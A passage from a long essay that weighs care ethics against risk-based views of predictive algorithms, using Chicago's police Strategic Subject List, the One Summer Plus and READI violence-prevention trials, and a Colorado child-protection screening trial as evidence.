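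Tronto argues that theorists of risk treat disasters as unintended consequences and fail to examine the conditions that produce them. With mad cow disease, she says, they ignored the economic pressures that led farmers to feed cattle the remains of other cattle. This is unfair to regulators, since Britain banned such feed in 1988, though only after cattle had fallen ill. A benefit office can make the same mistake of neglecting causes if it keeps refining its fraud model without asking why so many honest claimants fill in the form wrongly.

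### Why strangers have a claim

Unlike Noddings' carer, who knows the person she cares for, a county does not know most of the families it scores. The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers a reason why it still has obligations to them. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he begins with special duties that people accept without argument, such as those of parents to children or doctors to patients. He argues that the usual explanation, that the parent or doctor agreed to take on these duties, explains too little, because parents have duties even to children they never planned to have.

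His own explanation is that the child's interests depend heavily on what the parents do. In general, a party whose choices can affect another's interests has a responsibility to protect those interests, and the responsibility grows with the size of the effect. This holds even if the two have never met. When people are vulnerable to a group, its members must organise so that somebody acts.

On this account, Allegheny County owes a great deal to a family it can separate, whether or not the family asked for its attention, and the tool's developers owe the family something too. The argument also covers harm the organisation did not cause, which the common law mostly leaves out. Justice William Brennan dissented on similar grounds in DeShaney. Wisconsin had set up a system that directed reports of abuse to the county, so neighbours and doctors who reported abuse would assume that the county was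 dealing with it. Joshua depended on the county partly because of the state's arrangements.

Goodin was not a care ethicist, and a defender of the risk-based view could accept much of his argument. Tronto objects to speaking of "the vulnerable" as if they were a separate group, since everyone needs care throughout life and the well-off pay for more of theirs. This is a fair objection to the phrase, but it does little to weaken Goodin's argument, which depends on who can affect whom.

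### Applications to AI

In 2019 the philosopher Peter Asaro applied care ethics to predictive policing by contrasting two approaches to design. In the first, which he calls "Models of Threat", designers sort people or places into threats and non-threats and keep collecting data to make the sorting more accurate. They treat what the police will do with the result as a separate matter. In the second, an "Ethics of Care", designers aim to benefit everyone represented in the data as well as the system's users. They consider from the start which actions are available, including new ones that might make crime less likely, and use those actions to decide what data they need. Asaro illustrates the contrast with two programmes in Chicago.

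An invented example shows why the order matters. A housing office can give a $500 grant to one of two tenants. The first has a 40% chance of eviction but is so deeply in debt that the grant would lower that chance only to 38%. The second has a 20% chance, which the grant would lower to 5%. A model that predicts eviction ranks the first tenant higher, but the grant would reduce the second tenant's risk by far more (15 percentage points against 2). To see this, the office needs data on how much each tenant owes and what earlier grants achieved, which it might never collect if it aimed only to predict evictions.

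Asaro is right about the order, but a careful risk manager would agree with him, since the treatment effect also belongs in the threshold formula. Moreover, risk in his "Models of Threat" means the danger that people pose, not the harm a system may do to them. His criticism therefore applies to many police databases but much less to the best versions of the risk-based framing.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin address the people who use such systems. They argue that AI increases moral distance, the separation that makes it easier to harm someone. Part of this is distance of proximity, which is physical when a manager never meets the person affected, temporal when a model's effects appear long after its design, and cultural when a university applies one scale to grades from countries that mark differently. They note that only one student in twenty in Spain gets the top grade, so a simple conversion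 makes Spanish applicants look weaker than they are.

The rest is bureaucratic distance: staff defer to a manager or a machine, responsibility is spread over so many people that nobody feels it, and an organisation can follow its principles so rigidly that it overlooks the person it is dealing with. The main example is Amazon's automated system for rating delivery drivers and dismissing them by email. One mother lost her work after the app told her she was doing a "great" job.

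The paper offers no experiment of its own but draws on older research, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience in the early 1960s. Participants in those studies believed they were giving a man electric shocks on a scientist's orders. 65% went on to the highest shock when the man was in another room, 40% when he was in the same room, and 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate.

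Closeness also has drawbacks. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin accept that distance can make decisions more impartial, and in the studies that Grove pooled, experts did worse relative to statistical prediction when they had interviewed the person. Grove's result concerns the accuracy of forecasts, so it is compatible with the finding that closeness makes people less willing to inflict harm. An agency could use statistics to estimate danger and still require an official to meet the family before doing anything drastic.

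A system can be accurate, and the people using it considerate, even if its purpose is indefensible. In *In A Different Code*, Cohn (2020) argues that debates about fair and transparent AI tend to skip the question of what a system is for. He suggests that the fairness of an algorithm hardly matters if a government uses it to detain migrant children apart from their parents more efficiently. He approves of using AI to tell people about public money they may be entitled to. The same benefit records could also be used to look for overpayments, and a risk assessment that starts after a benefits office has chosen that use will not compare the two. However, Cohn takes his test of a good purpose, whether it helps the worst off, from John Rawls's theory of justice. He uses care ethics to correct a crude use of that test. For instance, a city that slowed private cars to favour buses might hurt disabled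 drivers and low-paid workers who have no bus service.

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane makes a related argument in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), drawing on Black feminist thought and on African philosophies in which people become who they are through others. She wants developers to start with the people a system is likely to harm most, and to put understanding before prediction. Suppose families with long public records are more likely to lose their children. A model can use that correlation to make predictions even if nobody knows what causes it. Birhane would want to know whether it reflects danger, poverty or closer surveillance, since each calls for a different response. The agency that designs the tool has time to find out, even though a screener handling an urgent call does not.

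The most ambitious recent attempt comes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Their "6-Pack of Care" turns Tronto's five phases into design principles and adds a sixth, that people must be able to hand over or shut down any system. The institute's *Civic AI* presents the framework as adding to existing approaches rather than replacing them. In a speech at Oxford, Tang (2026) phrased the principles as questions, such as who is accountable when a system fails and whether the people it harms can "force repair" instead of filing a complaint that nobody reads.

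Tang's main evidence is Taiwan's response to a 2024 wave of deepfake advertisements in which well-known people appeared to recommend fraudulent investments. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and selected 447 by lottery to reflect the population. These 447, who included victims of fraud, met online in 44 groups while AI transcribed the discussions and sorted the arguments. The core proposals won 85% support, and within a year advertisements impersonating people had fallen by 94%.

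Tang credits the fall in fraud to giving people a voice, but the project's own website, Civic AI, attributes it to a law that made platforms jointly liable. Liability is a standard tool of risk regulation. The case suggests that affected people can help choose a good rule, but it does not show that participation would have worked without the rule.

### Care for people who are far away

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* notes that critics have long accused care ethics of parochialism. Noddings gave them grounds in 1984, when she denied having an obligation to care for starving children in Africa because she could not complete a caring relation with them without neglecting people closer to her. An official who reasoned like this might do most for the claimants she knew or liked. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin quote a rule for companies, from Brian Burton and Craig Dunn, that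 has the same weakness. Managers who follow it protect the least advantaged from harm and then "privilege those stakeholders with whom you have a close relationship", and in a benefit office that second step would be favouritism.

Tronto responds that good carers must watch for parochialism and paternalism. She acknowledges the danger here but does not explain how to avoid it. The clinical ethicist Elizabeth Lanphier, interviewed in *Care and Institutions with Elizabeth Lanphier* (2022), points out that hospital staff care for many people with whom they have no intimate relationship. A nurse looks after a rude patient because he is on her ward. On Goodin's account, her duty depends on how far her actions affect the patient's interests, not on whether she likes him. Together these replies meet the objection for organisations, but only by adding an impartial principle to a theory that began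 with personal ties.

Tang and Green try to turn the weakness into a strength. They picture an AI system that looks after one river and has no ambition to manage the forest. Limiting a system's scope may well make it safer, but it does nothing for people outside that scope. For example, according to a Reuters investigation cited on their project's website, after Taiwan passed its law, Meta redirected the fraudulent advertisements to nearby places without such rules.

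### When there is not enough care to go round

Suppose a council has 100 hours of home care a week and 20 people who need ten hours each. If it gives everyone five hours, all of them might be inadequately fed and washed, but if it helps ten people properly, the other ten get nothing. Care ethics gives the council good reasons to visit all 20 and ask what they need most, and it might discover that some would manage with six hours. But if the needs still exceed 100 hours, the council will need more than attentiveness to decide whom to refuse. Cohn holds that judging whether someone's problem is worthy of care is as unethical as ignoring it, but no office with a budget could put that into practice.

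Tronto is more realistic, accepting that there will always be more needs than anyone can meet and that carers' own needs count too. She argues that an institution should have a recognised place where staff and the people they serve can argue about which needs come first, and that home-care workers should meet in paid time to compare difficult cases. This procedure would probably produce better priorities, and people who lost out would at least have been heard. But it cannot settle an urgent case on the day. Tang and Green's project therefore separates slow decisions, in which citizens set limits and priorities, from fast decisions made within those limits and priorities. That is sensible, but the citizens are then giving staff a rule, much like the thresholds that the risk-based view already uses.

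Goodin raised a further difficulty in *Reasons for Welfare* (1988). An official who has discretion over something people need and cannot get elsewhere can exploit them. Goodin therefore preferred benefits that people receive by right under fixed rules. Care that fits the individual requires discretion, and the asylum judges in Miami, who had a lot of it, reached very different decisions. Requiring officials to give reasons and allowing appeals can limit the abuse of discretion but not eliminate it.

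The objection therefore largely succeeds against care as a complete account of what deployers owe. The risk-based view has a smaller advantage here than its formula suggests, because the formula works only once somebody has decided how bad each outcome is. Tronto's procedure is a reasonable way to decide this.

### Who does the caring?

Software has no concern for anyone, so it may seem odd to discuss AI in terms of care. Tronto's position is clear from the title of a 2024 interview, *AI solutions don't substitute care*. Her theory also seems to raise a problem for institutions. She normally counts an activity as care only if a caring disposition goes with it, and a county, like a regression model, has no feelings.

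The usual reply is that the software does not need to care. According to Tang and Green's website, their framework "does not ask AI to feel care" and instead takes from care ethics a structure of duties and checks. An institution can adopt such a structure by giving its staff a purpose, making particular people responsible for particular needs, paying for the work and asking those who receive it how it went. Its employees supply the concern, provided it gives them enough time. The reply works as long as the duties stay with people and organisations, but the project sometimes describes them as the AI's own. Its Oxford page states that "AI must first 'care about'" people by identifying their needs, and describes taking care of them as an invitation to AI "to assume flexible responsibility". A deployer could use such wording to excuse itself. A model may help staff notice a claimant who has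 stopped opening her letters, but it cannot be accountable to her if they do nothing.

Gary (2026), in *Distortions of Care*, questions the common assumption that technology must distort care, and a text message reminding the claimant of her deadline might be exactly what she wants. She also needs someone to turn to when the message is wrong. In a poll of 61 people at a conference on Tang and Green's work, reported in Civic AI's *Community Voices on AI* (2026), 97% agreed that people should always be able to reach a real person in government services. That audience was likely to agree, but the demand for a real person follows directly from Tronto's account of responsibility. Meeting it costs money, and Tronto observes that institutions under financial pressure often cut the staff who give care and keep the managers. A benefit office that pays for its new system by cutting those staff will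 notice more needs and have fewer people to meet them.

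## Policing in Chicago: does the forecast matter, or what is done with it?

Peter Asaro takes his examples of threat and care from Chicago in 2012. That year, the police began to use statistical models to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot, and in the summer the city gave jobs to teenagers from schools in violent neighbourhoods. Asaro argues that the police treated people at risk as threats and achieved nothing, whereas the jobs programme offered help and violence fell. A later programme, READI Chicago, allows a fairer test. Like the police, its organisers used a forecast based on police records, but they offered jobs and therapy, and researchers chose at random which men received the offer.

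### The Strategic Subject List

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the police department's Strategic Subject List on the finding that gun violence spreads through social networks. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes the first version, which predicted who would become a homicide victim using only two kinds of link to earlier victims. Suppose police arrest Andre and Ben together for trespassing, and Ben is later murdered. Andre then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police had once arrested Carl with Andre, Carl has a second-degree link, even if he never met Ben. The model counted both kinds of link over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each additional link raised the predicted risk by more than the one before. For some people with many links, the formula implied odds of being murdered thousands of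 times those of the general public. This was more likely a quirk of the formula than a real estimate, so scores were capped at "500+".

Andre and Carl may never have hurt anyone. Yet later versions of the list predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. Saunders and colleagues criticise the list for failing to separate people at high risk of being shot from those who posed a high threat to others. The two groups overlap considerably, so a single list could suit a programme that offered both the same help. It is less suitable for a police officer, who has to decide whether to warn a man or investigate him.

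According to Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?*, the list's developer, Miles Wernick, compared the method to the way doctors identified smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer. This is a reasonable defence of the statistics, since the link is real even though most smokers never get lung cancer. But a doctor can help a patient stop smoking, while Andre can't undo his arrest with Ben and the police had no equivalent treatment to offer him.

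In March 2013, the department put 426 people on the list for a pilot. Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and anyone else with a score of 500 or more, but headquarters staff adjusted the selection using police intelligence. District commanders then had to decide how to use the list. Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and observed 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings. In 69% of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer.

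Most districts told officers to visit the people on the list or to approach any they happened to see. In one district, the commander or a colleague visited people at home with someone from a non-profit that helped former offenders, and warned them that they were in danger. The researchers could not find out whether anyone received services as a result. They doubted that the pilot as a whole should be called a prevention strategy.

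### What the pilot achieved

The department refused to choose at random who went on the list, so the researchers had to build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who were not on the list but had at least one link to a homicide victim. They estimated each person's probability p of being listed from age, arrest record, network links and other facts, then gave each unlisted person a weight of p/(1 − p). Someone with a 50% chance of being listed got a weight of 1, and someone with a 10% chance got a weight of 1/9. This method, called propensity score weighting, made the groups similar on most recorded facts, and the researchers adjusted for the main differences that remained.

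Over the following year, there was no statistically significant difference between people on the list and the comparison group in how likely they were to be shot or killed. The listed group's odds of being shot were about 20% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 63% lower to 75% higher. The pilot therefore provides no evidence that the list protected anyone, but it cannot rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Homicides fell citywide, but the decline began before the list appeared.

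Police did arrest more of the listed people for shootings, nine compared with five in the matched group. The researchers estimated that being on the list made such an arrest 2.88 times as likely, although the estimate rests on these few people. The department attributed the difference to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues considered this more plausible than the idea that police attention had provoked violence. Headquarters may also have already suspected some of these men when it chose them, which the weighting could not correct for. If the list helped solve shootings, it benefited the victims and their families, but officers were also using a forecast of who would be murdered to decide whom to suspect.

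The police contested RAND's conclusion (Upturn, 2017), and by then they were using a newer model. Its developers said that 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This forecast was much better than the one in the pilot, where 3 of 426 people were murdered within a year, but nobody had shown that the police response was any better.

### The end of the list

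The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score on the list by July 2018, because the model scored everyone police had arrested within a four-year period, whatever the offence. People who had survived a shooting but had never been arrested received no score, because the department had no identification number for victims. An organisation trying to protect people from gun violence would surely have looked for these survivors early on.

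The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander believed that about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but only 16.3% were confirmed gang members in the department's data. Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five of the model.

Officials had also found more uses for the scores, and the same score could lead to an offer of help or contribute to a prison sentence, depending on which official used it. A score could help someone get a referral to social services, and the county sheriff used scores for a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to manage anger and resolve conflicts. But commanders could also use scores to select people for a programme of tougher prosecution, and from 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports.

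The department shut down the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models. It had no plan to pay for them once the grants ended, and as late as August it had not obtained the model itself from the developers. The closure followed years of criticism, but it is not clear that the department had concluded its approach was wrong.

### One Summer Plus

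The jobs programme did not need a score for each teenager. The city invited applications from students at 13 schools in violent, low-income neighbourhoods. Those who joined had missed an average of six weeks of school in the previous year, and about a fifth had an arrest record. The programme could not afford to take everyone who applied, so researchers chose participants by lottery, which also let them measure the programme's effect.

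*Summer jobs reduce violence among disadvantaged youth* (Heller, 2014) reports results for 1,634 young people. Researchers randomly assigned them to a summer job, a summer job with training in social and emotional skills, or a control group (UChicago News, *Chicago summer jobs program for high school students dramatically reduces youth violence*). The jobs lasted eight weeks, with up to 25 hours of work a week at the minimum wage of $8.25 an hour. The training group spent some of those hours in lessons.

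Over 16 months, the control group had 9.1 arrests for violent crime per 100 young people, and the group offered jobs had 5.1 per 100, or 43% fewer. Most of the difference arose after the eight weeks had ended, so the jobs did more than keep teenagers busy. The training made no additional difference, according to J-PAL's *Summer Jobs Reduce Violence Among Youth Facing Barriers to Opportunity*. Perhaps the young people learned similar skills from the adults who supervised them at work, but the trial did not test this.

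Jonathan Davis and Heller (2020) found that arrests for violent crime also fell sharply in a second Chicago experiment, with a different group of young people. Employment and schooling did not improve in either experiment, and arrests for property crime may even have risen in later years. The effect on violence is still one of the better-supported findings in this field, because it comes from two randomised trials.

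### Is the contrast fair?

Asaro compares these results with those of the police list, but the two programmes differed in almost every way. One Summer Plus served school students who had applied for a job, while the people on the list hadn't applied for anything and had an average of almost 19 arrests each. A teenager who applies for a job may be much easier to help than a man in his twenties whom an officer visits uninvited.

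The measures of success also differ. Heller counted arrests for all violent crimes, most of which involve no gun, whereas the main question for the police pilot was whether fewer people were shot. Arrests are also a poor way to compare the two approaches, because a police list can increase arrests simply by directing officers to particular people. The evidence from One Summer Plus is stronger because jobs were assigned at random, whereas police staff chose who went on the list.

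So the comparison cannot show whether a summer job would have protected the men on the list. It also cannot show whether Chicago needed to abandon its forecast, because One Summer Plus differed from the list both in how it found people and in what it did for them. Asaro is right that the police put far more thought into ranking people than into what to do next. Testing his larger claim would require using a similar model to find people like those on the list, then offering them help.

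### READI Chicago

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) came close to doing this. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty organisation, set it up with local groups and university researchers after Chicago's homicide rate rose by 60% between 2015 and 2016. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) describes how READI recruited men in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. An algorithm identified some of them by using police records to predict who would be arrested for a violent gun crime, or be the victim of one, within 18 months. Local outreach workers referred others they considered at high risk. A smaller group were leaving jail or on parole.

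The algorithm combined victims and offenders in one score, as the police had. This caused less trouble here because both groups received the same offer. The men also resembled those on the police list. They had an average age of 25 and more than 17 previous arrests, and more than a third had already been shot.

Between August 2017 and March 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 2,456 men either to an offer from READI or to a control group that could look for help elsewhere. READI offered a subsidised job for up to 18 months, starting at about $11 an hour. Participants also attended cognitive behavioural therapy three mornings a week, where they practised noticing and questioning the thoughts that can lead from a minor insult to a shooting. Staff helped them find housing, legal advice and addiction treatment.

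The organisers originally wanted outreach workers only to recruit men. Within weeks, it was clear that participants needed continuing support with problems such as homelessness, family quarrels and threats from rival groups, so Heartland added this to the programme. Tronto would call this responsiveness, because the organisers changed the help after seeing how participants were getting on. The change also means that the trial tested a bundle of services, so nobody can say for certain how much each contributed.

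About 55% of the men offered the programme started it, a high figure for people with so many reasons to distrust institutions. The rate was 78% among men referred by outreach workers and 37% among those selected by the algorithm. Outreach workers often could not find the men the algorithm had chosen.

### What the READI trial found

The researchers decided in advance to judge READI mainly by an index of serious violence that gave equal weight to three outcomes over 20 months. The index improved slightly among participants, by 0.049 standard deviations, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). A difference at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time if the programme had no effect, so the main test did not show that READI reduced serious violence.

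The table shows the three outcomes separately and compares participants with similar men in the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the number of outcomes.

| Outcome over 20 months | All participants | Men referred by outreach workers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% lower (p = 0.13) | 79% lower (p = 0.03) |
| Shot or killed | 12% lower (p = 0.8) | 43% lower (p = 0.08) |
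| Arrests for other serious violence | 11% higher (p = 0.7) | Slightly lower, not significant |

The adjustment matters because the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find a false success. With three independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The 65% decline in arrests for shootings and homicides, or 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 participants, had a borderline p-value of 0.05 before adjustment. The result is promising, but another trial is needed to confirm it.

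Arrest records also miss most of the violence. In 2016, police made an arrest in about 5% of Chicago's non-fatal shootings and 26% of its homicides. Records of who has been shot are much more complete, because health workers in Illinois must report gunshot wounds to the police. The results for men referred by outreach workers are therefore more persuasive, since these men were less often shot as well as less often arrested for shootings. The researchers had planned to examine this group separately, but described such comparisons as exploratory. However, the result for being shot or killed is significant only at the looser 10% level.

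The conclusion also depends on how much more weight a murder is given than a robbery. When Bhatt and colleagues weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society, READI saved at least $182,000 per participant and perhaps as much as $916,000, compared with programme costs of about $52,000. The savings were statistically significant (p = 0.03 for the lower figure). As in the threshold formula, the weights cannot come from the data alone. Most people would count a murder as far worse than a robbery, so the equal weights in the main index probably understate the programme's value. But the estimated savings depend heavily on a small number of shootings, and the higher figure also includes a guess at crimes that never led to an arrest.

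The men referred by outreach workers may have done better because the workers selected men who were ready to change, and staff did report leaving out some who were still intent on settling a score. They may also have done better because they already knew and trusted the staff. Bhatt and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. They found that violence fell only among the outreach referrals whom the algorithm also rated as being at above-average risk, about a quarter of those referrals. There was no similar decline among men with equally high scores whom the algorithm alone had selected. This suggests that outreach workers and the algorithm were more useful together than separately, but the subgroups are too small to be confident of this.

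The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2025) has since published a study based on interviews with participants and visits to the programme between 2017 and 2022. It suggests that the therapy may have been crucial, because earlier research found that employment programmes do not reduce violence on their own. One Summer Plus is an exception, since a job alone worked as well as a job with training. Adult men with long arrest records may need something that teenagers do not, but no trial has compared a job alone to a job plus therapy for men like those in READI.

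A programme like this might also affect participants' friends, for better or worse. Craig, Heller and Rao (2022) examined this possibility in *A Preliminary Analysis of Spillovers in READI Chicago*. Their early results gave no clear sign that violence had shifted to other men in the study, but the sample was too small to settle the matter.

It is also unclear whether the benefits lasted. Columbia University's population research centre announced that Heller would present results in December 2025 from a 40-month follow-up of the men, which added hospital records (CPRC, 2025). The announcement gives no figures, and Heller's list of papers still had no link to the study in March 2026.

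### Risk is not the same as benefit

As in the example of the housing grant, the people at highest risk are not always those for whom the treatment effect is largest.

Suppose a city has 100 places on a violence prevention programme. It could give them to men who have a 20% chance of being shot, but whose lives are so dangerous that the programme would reduce this only to 19%. That would prevent 100 × 0.01 = 1 shooting. Or it could give them to men whose chance the programme would reduce from 8% to 4%. That would prevent 100 × 0.04 = 4 shootings. If the city filled the places in order of risk, highest first, it would choose the first group, and three more people would be shot than if it had chosen the second.

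Something like this may have happened in READI. The men referred by the algorithm had an average predicted risk of 14%, compared with 9% for those referred by outreach workers, but the programme produced clear benefits only for the outreach workers' referrals. But the case is less clear-cut than the invented one. In the control group, the two sets of men were involved in gun violence at similar rates, which means that the outreach workers had recognised dangers that did not appear in police records. And among the outreach workers' referrals, men with higher scores benefited more.

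Cities could in principle do more good by predicting treatment effects instead of risk. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that, in simulations with accurate estimates of the effects, selecting people by expected benefit did better than selecting them by risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping those at highest risk. But real datasets often contained too little information to estimate who would benefit. An agency can learn to predict risk from its ordinary records, but to estimate effects, it generally needs to compare similar people who did and did not receive help. Even READI, with 2,456 men, produced only tentative findings about subgroups. The 2024 paper also found that selecting people by risk usually did more good than selecting them at random, so a risk score can be a reasonable substitute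 until better evidence exists.

A care ethicist could also object if the men with a 20% risk were left out because they are hard to help. They have the greatest need, and an organisation that took responsibility for them would look for something that worked better, such as a move to another neighbourhood. This is a good reason to change the programme or add another, but a weaker reason to give these men places that would do them little good while other men go without.

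### Should a city keep the forecast?

The best argument for keeping a forecast is that a programme can prevent more violence among people where more would otherwise occur. Among average Chicagoans, there were 0.21 shootings or killings per 100 people over 20 months, so even a perfect programme for 100 residents chosen at random would prevent only about 0.2. In READI's control group, the figure was 11 per 100, so a programme that reduced it by only 12% would prevent 1.3, about six times as many. The men in the study made up fewer than one in a thousand Chicagoans, but without READI they would have accounted for about 6% of the city's shooting and homicide victims.

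By the same reasoning, the 2013 police pilot had little chance of reducing the city's murder rate, whatever officers did. Only 3 of Chicago's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list, so protecting everyone on it would have prevented less than 1% of the murders. Asaro mostly blames the police response, but the first forecast also identified too few of the victims.

The response affects how accurate a forecast needs to be. Saunders and colleagues point out that false alarms matter less when the intervention is harmless and cheap, and the threshold formula shows by how much. If a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, officers should act only when the risk is above 10%. If an unnecessary offer of help does a tenth as much harm as the visit, the ratio becomes 90 and the threshold falls to 1/91, or about 1.1%. A programme as expensive as READI would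 run out of places long before it reached everyone above that level. A man who doesn't need the programme can also turn it down, which he cannot do with police surveillance.

The evidence favours help over police contact alone, because READI and One Summer Plus showed signs of reducing violence in randomised trials, while the police pilot led to more arrests and no measurable protection. This does not prove that Chicago's police would have saved lives by changing their response, since no study has randomly assigned similar men to either police attention or a job with therapy. The evidence also supports keeping a forecast as one way of finding people who need help, alongside outreach workers who know the neighbourhood. There is much less reason to put the score in arrest reports, where it cannot help the person avoid being shot.

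## Does a score help or displace knowledge of a particular family?

A child protection worker deciding about a family can look closely at it or rely on statistics about thousands of others. Care ethicists trust the close look, because good help depends on details such as who has just moved into the home and what the mother needs. They worry that a score calculated from old records will distract workers from these details. Defenders of the risk-based view trust the statistics more, because workers differ in what they notice and, as the research on statistical and expert judgement suggests, vivid details can mislead them. READI's results in Chicago offered tentative evidence that outreach workers and an algorithm did better together, but only in small subgroups. Child protection provides stronger evidence, since several agencies have let researchers compare what workers do with and without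 a score.

### What screeners already know

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how Allegheny County's call screeners worked before the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Screeners could look up records on everyone named in a report, from arrests to earlier stays in foster care. The county expected them to do this systematically, but gave them little guidance on how to use the records and could not check whether they had opened them. Screeners also did not find out what happened to the children afterwards, except in rare cases when a child died. This weakens the argument for trusting their experience, because people seldom improve at a judgement if they never learn whether they were right.

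Even a conscientious screener would struggle with the volume of records. A single call can involve several children and adults, and Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues point out in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* that workers find it hard to use everyone's histories systematically. A representative of Allegheny County told the policy newsletter Statecraft that the call itself may give screeners only a brief account from someone who doesn't know the full story.

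The tool condenses the records into its score, which predicts removal from home. It uses only information that the screener could have looked up. If it helps, it does so by saving time or weighing the facts more consistently.

But workers also know things that are hard to enter in a database. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared an older risk assessment, which more than 30 American states had adopted, with the notes of caseworkers who used it. The scores often did not match what the same workers had written about the risks to a family. This suggests that a model trained on such scores would miss much of what the workers saw, though the mismatch does not prove that the notes were right.

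### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes the best test so far, a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers meet there on weekday mornings to discuss new reports. One member looks up the family's records, another takes notes, and the team must agree on whether to send an investigator. The teams send one for about 30% of reports.

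The Colorado tool came from the same research centre as Allegheny's and also predicted removal within two years. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection, and it did not use the new allegation. A child with a score of 1 had less than a 0.5% chance of removal, compared with 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20.

Between November 2020 and March 2022, the county randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to a treatment group or a control group. Teams could see the score on their screen when discussing families in the treatment group, but not families in the control group. A family stayed in its group if someone reported it again, so the control group went without scores throughout, except for 80 children whose households had changed. Teams were free to ignore the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases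 where they could see it.

To measure harm independently of the agency's own decisions, Grimon and Mills obtained hospital records from across the state. They built an index that gave equal weight to six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries and drug exposure.

Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower on this index when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. This result was borderline (p = 0.068), with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 29%. The share of children in the worst 1% on the index fell from 1.5% in the control group to 0.6%, a difference of about 20 children.

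The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index or the analysis of the worst 1%. A simple count of visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). Doctors diagnosed maltreatment itself too rarely for the trial to detect a change. But all six kinds of visit became less frequent. For some children in the group with scores, a fault prevented the team from seeing the score, and these children did about as well as the control group, which makes it more likely that seeing the score made the difference. The trial is good but not conclusive evidence that the tool protected children.

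The evidence on race is thinner. In the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similarly low score. Teams with the tool investigated both at about the same rate. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The health gap between disadvantaged children and others also appeared to halve, but this could easily be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper called that result highly significant because of a statistical error, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

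### How a score can redirect attention

Teams did not investigate high scorers more often than before, though that would have been the obvious explanation. The total number of investigations also stayed the same. The teams chose different families for reasons other than high scores.

Two findings suggest that the teams made better choices about whom to investigate. Children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer of the hospital visits in the index than similar children in the control group. Since no investigator had visited either set of children, the difference must have come from which children the teams chose not to investigate. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of the children, up from 6%. The investigators did not normally know the score, so they are unlikely to have simply looked harder.

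Grimon and Mills propose that the score redirected the teams' attention by summarising the family's history in one number, which left workers more time to think about the new allegation and how it fitted that history. Teams with a score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and were also more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all of the reduction in harm occurred in complicated cases, such as those where the team had written that something was unclear or had talked for at least 15 minutes.

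This account is plausible, but a slight change in vocabulary is weak evidence of how people think. Any reminder of the family's history might also have had the same effect. The trial did not compare the score with a short written summary, which could have told workers what was in the file and how worrying it was.

The teams may also have considered how much difference a visit would make. A high score often reflects problems the agency already knows about. The agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. If a neighbour repeats an allegation that an investigator looked into last spring, another visit may achieve little, even if the score is 19. A visit could do far more for a child with a score of 8 whose mother's violent former partner has just moved back in. The model cannot distinguish these cases because its inputs do not include what the caller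 said.

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, they found no sign that children would have been safer than they were with a team that used the score as it saw fit. The agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own, without reducing harm to those children any further.

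They also considered a rule like Allegheny's, under which the highest scores lead to an investigation by default. In the control group, children with a score of 20 whom the team did not investigate later suffered much more harm than average (0.6 standard deviations). When teams could see the score, the difference was only 0.1. So a default might protect children whom workers would otherwise overlook, but in this county, showing workers the score achieved most of the benefit.

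The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that a score necessarily displaces attention to the particular family. It supports the more modest claim that somebody has to know what is happening in this family now and have the authority to act on it. The results would not have justified replacing the agency's teams with a score threshold.

### When workers explain the score away

Another Colorado study is less encouraging. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to use a tool much like the one Grimon and Mills studied. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's history.

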